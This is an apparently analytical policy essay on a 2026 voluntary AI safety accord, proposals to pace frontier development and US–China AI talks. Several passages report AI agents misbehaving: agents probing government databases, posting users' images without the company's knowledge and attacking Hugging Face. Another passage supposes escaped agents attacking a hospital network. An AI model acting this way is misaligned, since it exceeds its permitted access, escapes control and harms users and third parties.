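The accord doesn't limit the pace of development. The signatories didn't cap training compute, agree on a waiting period or name a capability at which they would stop. A lab could double its speed and still have all four layers in place. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which amounts to a safety pledge. The accord could lead to restraint in only two ways. A bad audit might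 persuade a board to delay a model, though no company promised to do so, and the regular meetings could eventually produce common limits.

The wording is weak too. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) points out that the companies only "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers. A company that doesn't adopt them therefore breaks no commitment. The word "will" appears only in the promise to hold meetings.

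That reading is slightly too harsh, because near the end the signatories add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which sounds like a promise about their own conduct. But they set no deadline, so a company that had done nothing by December could say it was still working on it.

### The foreign-investment test

CFIUS reviews foreign investments that might endanger national security. It can allow one if the companies agree to precautions, and by law those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The former official thinks the Accord leaves all four requirements for others to arrange. A clause-by-clause reading gives a more mixed result.

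| Clause | Effective if kept? | Verifiable? | Monitorable? | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal controls** | Partly, since each company sets its own standard | Not from outside | Only through the auditor | No |
| **Internal checking team** | Partly, since it answers to the same managers | Its existence, if the company discloses it | Hardly | No |
| **Outside auditor** | Yes, with broad access and freedom to publish | Yes, if the company names the auditor | Depends on the contract | No |
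| **Board committee** | Depends on how independent the directors are | Yes, if the company names its members | Partly, through company reports | No |
| **Regular meetings** | Only if they produce demanding standards | Yes, if the companies publish the results | Yes, on the same condition | No |

The outside auditor is potentially the strongest of these, but its strength depends mostly on details the signatories left out. They didn't choose a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can pick its own auditor and decide how much to show. They also didn't promise the employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI had offered earlier that month. The board committee has a similar weakness at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace the directors.

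Companies accept strict terms from CFIUS because the president can block their deals if they refuse. The White House had no such leverage over the labs, which did not need permission to keep training models. An auditor can raise the chance of catching a lab that cheats, but the signatories set no penalty for cheating.

### When a broken promise is deception

The Federal Trade Commission might be able to supply one. The law that created the FTC forbids deceptive business practices, and a company can deceive people by breaking a promise it made voluntarily. The agency has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices, but it doesn't have to prove intent.

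The FTC has used this power for years against companies that broke their own privacy and security promises. In 2020 it accused Zoom of telling users that their video calls had end-to-end encryption when they didn't. Zoom paid no fine, but it agreed to run a security programme and let an outside assessor check it regularly.

The FTC would have a strong case against a lab that told customers an independent auditor had tested its controls when no auditor existed, particularly if businesses had relied on that claim when giving the lab's agents access to their computers. The case would be weaker if the lab had hired an auditor but shown it only two minor systems, because the signatories never said how much an auditor should see. The FTC would have no case against a lab for doubling its speed of development.

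The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling left it only a slower way to get refunds for consumers. It normally gets an order, often lasting 20 years, that sets rules for the company's conduct. The FTC can seek fines if the company breaks the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order.

Deception law could therefore turn one lab's vague promise into a binding duty to accept outside checks, but probably not for years, and it wouldn't bind the lab's rivals. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a lab that says nothing about audits can't mislead anyone about them. Still, it gives self-regulation some force without a new law. That should appeal to supporters such as Londono (2026), who considers the Accord in many ways a positive step (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative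 Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute).

### The FTC investigation

The day after the signing, an official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. The newsletter AI Central reports that the investigation had already been going on for weeks, so it can't have been a way of enforcing the Accord.

It concerned what the companies had disclosed about a series of incidents with their agents and how they had contained them. AI Central writes that OpenAI's agents had spent months probing government databases, including that of Australia's national healthcare system, and that they had also posted users' images on public websites without the company's knowledge.

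The FTC planned to send civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas, and to make executives testify. These powers let it obtain evidence that an invited evaluator never sees. It also wanted evidence from METR, which had examined several of the incidents. But the investigation could make voluntary access harder to get, because a lab may show its evaluator less if it expects the evaluator's notes to end up with the government.

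An investigation like this can end in a lawsuit, a settlement or no action. The FTC normally keeps its demands confidential during an investigation, so one can infer little about its progress from a lack of news in the following months.

### Who liked the Accord

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised its "tremendous self-policing aspect". Axios summed up his terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

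He also signed an executive order that day telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. They had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition. The renaming is partly branding, but if Congress turns the Accord into law, a definition like this could help determine which companies the law covers.

Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Amodei later wrote that it "advocated similar steps" to his embedded evaluators. He overstated the similarity, because an auditor who visits once a year would satisfy the Accord's text.

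House Speaker Mike Johnson stressed that the Accord was voluntary, while Senator Elizabeth Warren called it "a recipe for disaster". Some critics thought the Accord rewarded the labs for incidents they should have answered for.

AI Central argues on behalf of smaller companies and open-weight developers that the signatories already had all four layers, so signing required nothing new of them. It adds that if Congress later writes the same layers into law, the leading labs will have drafted the rules and complied in advance, while their smaller competitors will have to build audit teams and board committees from scratch.

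The first half of the argument is convincing because, by Downs and colleagues' standard, an agreement has no depth if companies already do what it calls for. The second half, like Amodei's September plan, depends on whether a law would cover only the most capable models.

In September the labs accepted a document with no role for a regulator, although they had asked for more a few weeks earlier. Amodei had wanted government help with a slowdown, and OpenAI had dropped its opposition to safety bills in California. In June the labs had also welcomed an executive order on reviewing frontier models, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane had said that safety frameworks should come from "democratic institutions", as Fortune (2026) reported.

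### Amodei's five principles

Two months later Amodei returned to the subject with proposals for a law. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 30 November, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports his reason, which is that a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public. He wants binding rules like those for aircraft and medicines, built on five principles:

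1. **Risk assessment.** A lab would assess a new frontier model when it starts to train it or use it internally, and not only before release. It would also have to report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for biological and cyber risks, loss of control and other threats to national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
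3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab would have to admit them, and they could work for the government.
4. **A speed limit.** A lab would have to wait before using a much more capable model to build the next one.
5. **Pacing.** An agency would set capability thresholds and stop labs from passing them without matching safeguards.

The first three would make the Accord's promises compulsory and give a regulator the power to act on them. The last two would limit development itself, which the Accord does not do.

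For the fifth principle, Amodei prefers thresholds to a cap on computing power. He suggests that CAISSI, the AI safety body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, could set them, but he proposes no figures. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the agency could stop a model for inadequate safeguards even if the model posed no imminent danger. Anthropic promised something similar in its own policy until February, when it said it couldn't keep such a promise alone. A law would remove that excuse by holding its American rivals to the same rule.

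Amodei added several conditions. The law should cover only frontier companies and leave states free to pass stronger rules. People should still be able to sue a lab that obeys the law if the lab carelessly causes harm. He also wants Congress to pass three bills that would restrict China's access to chips.

### How the speed limit would work

Amodei accepts that labs already use AI to help build AI. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. He thinks models may soon be capable of this, and calls it "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

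He compares the waiting period to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away. The danger in AI development is that each generation of models could shorten the time needed to build the next. Suppose a lab needs 120 days to build its next model, and each later model takes half as long as the one before. The first six generations then take about 236 days, and all later generations together take less than four more days.

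A compulsory wait changes this by setting a minimum time between generations. Häggström assumes that reaching a critical level might take six generations from the start of rapid self-improvement. If each generation has to wait, the example works out as follows.

| Waiting period | Most generations in a year | Time for six generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 8 months |
| 14 days (Anthropic's trial) | 26 | 10½ months |
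| 60 days | 6 | 20 months |
| 90 days | 4 | 26 months |

The figures are only illustrative, but they show why Häggström found 14 days so inadequate, since that would add less than three months. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the "extra year or two" he hoped for in September.

The real delay would be shorter, because labs could keep working with their older models during the wait. A wait also limits how many improvements a lab can make in a year but not how large each one is, so a lab that can improve its models only four times a year has good reason to make each improvement as big as possible. Amodei's fifth principle would have to address these larger jumps, since a threshold applies however fast a lab reaches it.

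The exception for safety work would cause disputes too, because some safety research also makes models more capable. The method used to train chatbots to follow instructions, for example, came partly out of safety research and made them much more useful and easier to sell. An evaluator could confirm from a lab's records that a new model had worked only on alignment for two months, and still be unable to tell whether the results would make the next model more powerful.

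### Measuring capability

The waiting period would apply only to a model that is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones, so somebody has to define that phrase. Without a definition, a lab could release ten small improvements, none of them big enough to trigger a wait. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had to wait.

Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Developers would not cross a limit until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". Pachocki thought AI could start to speed up its own development as soon as 2027.

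Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text. The evaluator shows the model a passage one word (or piece of a word) at a time and records the probability p that it gave to each word that actually came next. For n words,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the words in a passage. If a model gives the words of a four-word passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. The model is about as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for every lab's models.

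Perplexity has advantages for an agreement. It is a single number that improves smoothly as models grow, and an evaluator can measure it in an afternoon on text the lab has never seen. Diario TI reports that Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure.

But perplexity mostly captures what a model learns in its first and longest stage of training. Labs then use reinforcement learning to make models better at tasks such as programming, which can greatly improve their abilities while leaving their perplexity unchanged or worse. A limit based on perplexity alone would push labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning. A lab could also deliberately train a model to predict the test passages badly. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to catch both. He didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

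Evaluators have also tried to directly estimate how fast a lab is progressing. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by Diario TI, METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress had almost doubled in a year, mainly because it was using its own AI. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. If a law depended on such estimates, a regulator would need the power to see that evidence, even if the public could not see it.

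### What Anthropic did on its own

Amodei also listed steps that Anthropic had already taken, calling them experiments rather than permanent commitments. Besides the 14-day wait and the training delay of at least six weeks, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards. Parekh writes that more than 100 others were following, including several of the company's most senior capability leads. Anthropic had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. It would resume general releases of new frontier models once it was better at detecting misuse.

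Moving the staff may matter more than the six-week delay, because senior researchers who spend a year on security aren't spending it on making models more powerful. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Hot Air quoted an X user who suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the slip as restraint. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it was deliberate, though METR's staff inside the company probably could.

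Anthropic's rivals kept developing frontier models. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that a Google manager said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. This supports Amodei's argument for a law, since one lab's delay does little to slow the field.

### OpenAI's limits without a law

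Altman described to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. He called Pachocki's essay the most important thing the company had published in a while. He also pointed out that the labs had agreed in the Accord to establish common standards, and said that discussing perplexity could further that goal.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* describes two principles. The first limits how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The second ties capability thresholds to safeguards, much as Amodei's fifth principle does.

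The first principle goes further than anything Amodei proposed. His thresholds rise as safety improves, while a limit tied to human intelligence might never move. But he would let a government agency stop a lab, whereas Altman and Brockman don't mention laws or the government. Their complaint that a company acting alone may put itself at a disadvantage is the usual argument for a binding rule. Limits agreed among rivals would also carry an antitrust risk that limits set by Congress avoid.

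### Alexandr Wang and the "default path"

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay a few hours after Pachocki's. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang had co-written, relied on the threat of sabotage to keep rival states from racing. His new essay was about what the labs themselves were doing.

Wang argued that models are now intelligent enough and lack only practical knowledge and the chance to run experiments. His main evidence was that a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, two days earlier. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* explains that Wang expects models to automate AI research because he considers it much less demanding than such a proof.

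He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unrestricted recursive self-improvement, or of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. He criticised a "lazy" belief in the industry that superintelligence is inevitable and only needs to be made safe, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He wanted all the labs to do something "meaningfully different" from the "default path".

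He didn't say what, or whether Meta was on that path. Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) reports that readers questioned his part in the race. Meta had paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of his previous company, Scale AI, and put him in charge of catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Wang replied the next day that Meta had delayed its model Muse for months and had been a leader on the Accord. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces the reply, in which Wang also said that Zuckerberg wanted every lab to spend the "vast majority" of its computing power on customers instead of recursive self-improvement.

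That is the closest Meta came to proposing a limit, and auditors could check it fairly easily. But the rule would fix only the share of chips used for research, so a lab that kept the share at 20% and doubled its total chips would also double the number it uses for research. The rule would also suit Meta, which has billions of users to serve.

### The objections to Amodei's plan

Safety-minded critics mostly thought the plan was too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI says the waiting periods are too short and that progress could still speed up dramatically. The table above partly supports him. Even with a 90-day wait, a lab could produce four generations a year, and the only limits Amodei set on how much better each could be were thresholds that nobody had yet defined.

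Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one at a time. They argue that nobody knows how to tell reliably whether a future model will be dangerous, so a regulator would end up giving dangerous companies "a stamp of approval". If they are right, the second and fifth principles both fail, because they depend on tests. The waiting period would be less affected, because it applies to any much more capable model and doesn't require anyone to know whether the model is dangerous.

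Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that states should be free to go further and that labs should stay liable for harm. He doubts that the rules, including the duty to test, would constrain labs. The major labs already test their models and bring in outsiders, so he thinks the duty would change little unless a bad result has consequences. Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept a separate one that it treats as its real policy, and he expects less careful companies to do worse.

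He also thinks Amodei never explains why he is confident that labs can build superintelligence safely, or how Anthropic would notice if they couldn't. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. The promise is worth little without some idea of what evidence would change his mind, and he gives none in the essay's discussion of pausing.

Other critics feared the regulator more than the labs. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, called the plan "Skynet with a press office", after the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He pointed out that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. A company or a president would have good reason to try to capture an agency that could block training. Amodei's plan offers some protection, since the agency could block a model only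 through a defined administrative process, but he left the details to Congress.

Hot Air objects that the law would bind only American labs. It cites a ranking in which the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, was 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One ranking can't show how far behind a country is, but if the gap is that small, American labs have much less room to slow down than Amodei assumes. He thinks they are at most 6 to 12 months ahead. The 12 to 18 months that his speed limit could add would use up even a 12-month lead, unless export controls slowed China by a similar amount or Chinese labs agreed to wait as well.

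### The bills in Congress

Few of these ideas had reached Congress as legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. It would permanently outlaw AI that exceeds human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until the federal government had comprehensive rules. Common Dreams reports that Sanders compared AI development to a car speeding towards a cliff and said the driver should brake, not merely slow down. The bill was still a proposal when Casar promoted it again in reply to Amodei on 30 November.

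By contrast, an industry draft that became public in October would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. Charlie Bullock, policy director at the legal research group LawAI, says it is the only federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted. Both provisions contradict the essay that Amodei published a month later.

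A critic quoted by Hot Air found another mismatch. Amodei says his rules are meant for frontier companies, but sample legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress reportedly defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Today's leading models are trained with about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much, and California and New York laws set the threshold at 10²⁶.

A company with 1,000 H100 chips, worth about $30 million, could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in four months but would need 32 years to reach 10²⁷, by the arithmetic used earlier for treaty limits. The 10²⁵ threshold would therefore cover companies far from the frontier, which is what smaller developers had feared from the Accord. Congress could fix this by raising the threshold or by covering only models close to the best available.

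Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress elected in November takes over. Amodei's five principles weren't a bill at the end of November. He called them "an early outline" and said getting as many as possible into law would be one of his top priorities. Bullock predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong legislation, and suggested that someone write the bill the essay describes and publicly ask the company whether it supports it.

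## The US–China talks on AI, May to December 2026

An American law would leave Chinese labs free to continue, so Amodei's plan depended on an agreement between the US and China. The two governments started talking about AI in 2026, at three summits between May and November. They discussed how to warn each other of accidents and whether to let AI make decisions in war, but neither offered to slow its own labs.

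### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to begin an official dialogue on AI, and their officials met in Geneva the following May, according to Fudan University. In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included that statement in their written accounts of the meeting. As late as July 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called that statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

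The promise not to let a computer launch nuclear weapons was shallow by Downs and colleagues' standard, since neither country had announced any plan to do so. It was also impossible to check, because an inspector would have to examine the systems through which a national leader orders a launch. But it was short and clear, and both sides had put it in writing. The Geneva talks ended when the American administration changed. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the talks were staffed.

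### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Xi in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A few days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the two leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would start a dialogue, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) that the summit as a whole had produced few major new deals and had not changed the underlying competition.

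The first session took place in September as part of wider trade talks, a few days before Xi came to Washington. The American side, led by Treasury Secretary Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the consultations as candid, in-depth and constructive. In public at the White House on 24 September, however, Xi urged that AI remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

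The White House published the results late the following night. The two countries had set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The dialogue would meet again by November. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

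The two governments did not agree on what to call the technology. The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's statement referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). According to Reuters, Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the new term. Two months later, the Chinese foreign ministry used "super intelligence" when it reported Trump's words but "AI" when it reported Xi's.

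The difference in wording could matter if the two sides disagree about what the channel covers. An attack like the one on Hugging Face in July would not count as an SI incident if "super intelligence" had the narrow meaning researchers give it, but the Chinese wording clearly covers such an attack.

### What an incident channel does

Suppose AI agents escape from a lab in Shanghai and attack an American hospital network. American officials can see that the attack comes from China but can't tell whether the Chinese government ordered it. Through an incident channel, Beijing could quickly explain that the agents had escaped, list the machines they were using and suggest how to block them, and Washington could ask questions before it retaliated. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people compared the channel to the Cold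 War "red telephone", the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis.

A warning helps only if the other side can believe it. Suppose American officials think one such attack in five is deliberate. If China reports 90% of real accidents and falsely claims an accident after half of its deliberate attacks, a report lowers the estimated chance of a deliberate attack from 20% to about 12%, and silence raises it to about 56%. But if China claims an accident after every deliberate attack, a report leaves the estimate at about 22%, so it gives no reassurance. Details that the other government can check, such as computer logs and addresses, are therefore more useful than the call itself.

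When one government calls, the other also has to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

The channel doesn't limit development, because it is used only after something has gone wrong. Neither government has to announce a training run, cap computing power or make a lab wait before using a new model. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow didn't limit missiles either, and both superpowers went on to build thousands more. A good channel could make racing slightly more attractive by lowering the risk that an accident starts a war.

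The channel could also have the opposite effect if candid reports of accidents convinced each government that it was endangering itself by racing. It resembles the secure link between officials that MIRI had suggested as an early step towards a treaty, but it does not include the advance notice of large training runs that MIRI also wanted.

Neither government had publicly defined an incident, so it is hard to judge how much candour to expect. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that by November the two sides had agreed only "in principle to explore" a notification system. Bessent was more definite in a speech on 10 November, saying they had agreed to establish a direct channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

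Bessent also expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. That may be more useful for restraint than the channel, because two governments that want to stop labs at a dangerous level of capability must first agree on how to measure it.

### Humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent, who sat beside Trump at the start of the meeting, told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he presented this as one of the main achievements of the trip.

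In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a person had approved the launch of the operation, which a rule requiring a person to take part in every military decision would prohibit.

VOA reported that neither version appeared in any written statement after the talks. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. He didn't mention armed forces in that passage, and Chinese officials presented the call as his proposal, not as something Trump had accepted.

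| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Shenzhen, according to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Use of nuclear weapons | All military decisions, or only major operations | AI in general |
| **Role of humans** | Control | Involvement | Control |
| **Form** | Written accounts from both governments | Television interview | Xi's proposal in a written account |

Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, and nothing Xi said in the Chinese account contradicts him. But without agreed wording, either government can later deny the promise or claim that it meant less.

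Even a written promise would be hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation for ten minutes or approved it in two seconds. To find out, inspectors would need access to military command software and its records, which would reveal how a country plans to fight. This is an extreme case of the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

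The two governments could check smaller things. They could agree on a sentence and both publish it. Each could publish its rules on which decisions need a human, and officers could demonstrate the procedures in a joint exercise. The rules and the exercise would show what each military plans to do, but not what its commanders would do in a war.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make. He said China's army wants AI to help it act faster than its opponents. The United States has similar ambitions. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September.

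The understanding might not require much of the Pentagon, because a 2023 directive already required it to design autonomous weapons so that people could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

### Why neither government offered to slow down

EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts Trump's statement in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" with Xi's call there for coordination. Xi asked for safety rules and human control, which don't limit how fast a lab can develop AI, so he was seeking less restraint than the contrast suggests.

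Beijing had already responded coldly to the call for a slowdown. On 14 September, when reporters asked about Amodei's first essay, Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The foreign ministry wanted countries to promote AI in an open and inclusive way, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. The Global Times called Amodei's mix of pacing and chip controls a "Cold War playbook".

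China also stands to gain from international rules that don't slow AI development. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards, and China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones (Asia Times, 2026). Common standards would give Beijing a say in how other countries use AI. China may still be genuinely concerned about safety. The head of its Ministry of State Security, the country's main intelligence agency, has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026).

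American officials gave competition as their main reason. Bessent said that the United States led and "must stay ahead", and that its best defence against dangerous Chinese models was to have labs at the frontier. He also claimed that any AI-based attack people see comes from Chinese models. This is wrong, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The broader argument, that a country needs strong AI to defend itself against strong AI, doesn't depend on that claim.

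The White House was also wary of international bodies. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Trump was more open to a deal with China alone. On 20 November he said the technology "may be too super" and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would cover or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as regulation didn't destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

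This is consistent with rejecting "globalist regulation", because two governments can agree on rules without creating a global regulator. It is harder to reconcile with his remark at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins". A president who believes that could accept guardrails on how armies use AI but would have little reason to limit how fast American labs improve it.

### The chip rules of 16 November

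Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department released a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres outside China, for example in Malaysia. The United States already restricted sales of these chips to Chinese companies. The new rule could hold back Chinese AI far more than anything the leaders agreed in Shenzhen.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together towards the limit. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo.

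The measure for each chip is roughly its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives about 15,800 units. The threshold therefore equals about 750 H100s, which matches the TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

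By the arithmetic used earlier for treaty limits, 750 chips would take about five months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than 40 years to reach 10²⁷, the scale of today's leading models. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips for ordinary business, but it would need the American government's approval to rent enough to train a frontier model. It could also rent a smaller number in each of several data centres, as long as the centres didn't share the work. The rule doesn't affect chips that China makes for itself.

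Suppliers must also get licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. Data centres that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was meant to stop companies from evading existing controls. It gave no reason for releasing the rule that week. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting.

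The most likely explanation is politics inside the administration. The bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for a department to say about its own regulation. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent takes a harder line. Bessent later played down the split.

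Some reports also connect the timing to Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favoured chip sales to China, had resigned days earlier amid allegations that a woman he was involved with worked for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusation "groundless". Before Huang resigned, Nvidia said its board had no reason to think that company secrets or national security had been compromised. Whether or not the allegation is true, the episode weakened the case for selling chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions another pressure, the expectation that Congress would closely examine the administration's chip policy.

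None of this proves why officials chose that week. They might have wanted leverage, but a government usually has more leverage before it carries out a threat than after.

The rule may also be open to a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that the bureau used to say it had no authority over renting out computing power, and that the bureau had supported a bill to expand its authority.

China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and on 17 November Beijing warned of countermeasures. One strong option was to resume its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, since chipmakers need some of these minerals. China had suspended the ban, but the suspension was due to end later that month, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

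Chinese officials left chips out of their account of the summit, however, and didn't cancel the AI talks. In July 2024, by contrast, China suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. The AI talks survived their first serious dispute, but because they grew out of trade negotiations, a worse dispute over chips could still end them.

### How the talks were received

After the Washington summit, analysts quoted in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) were fairly positive and rated the new AI channel as more important in the long term than the extended tariff truce.

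Chinese experts mostly wanted the two governments to carry out what they had already agreed. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the two presidents. That is a sensible test for an incident channel, since an emergency may leave no time to arrange a call between leaders. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University welcomed the friendly tone but thought the summit would not change America's decision to compete with China. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, wanted Washington to deal with the friction its new chip rule had caused.

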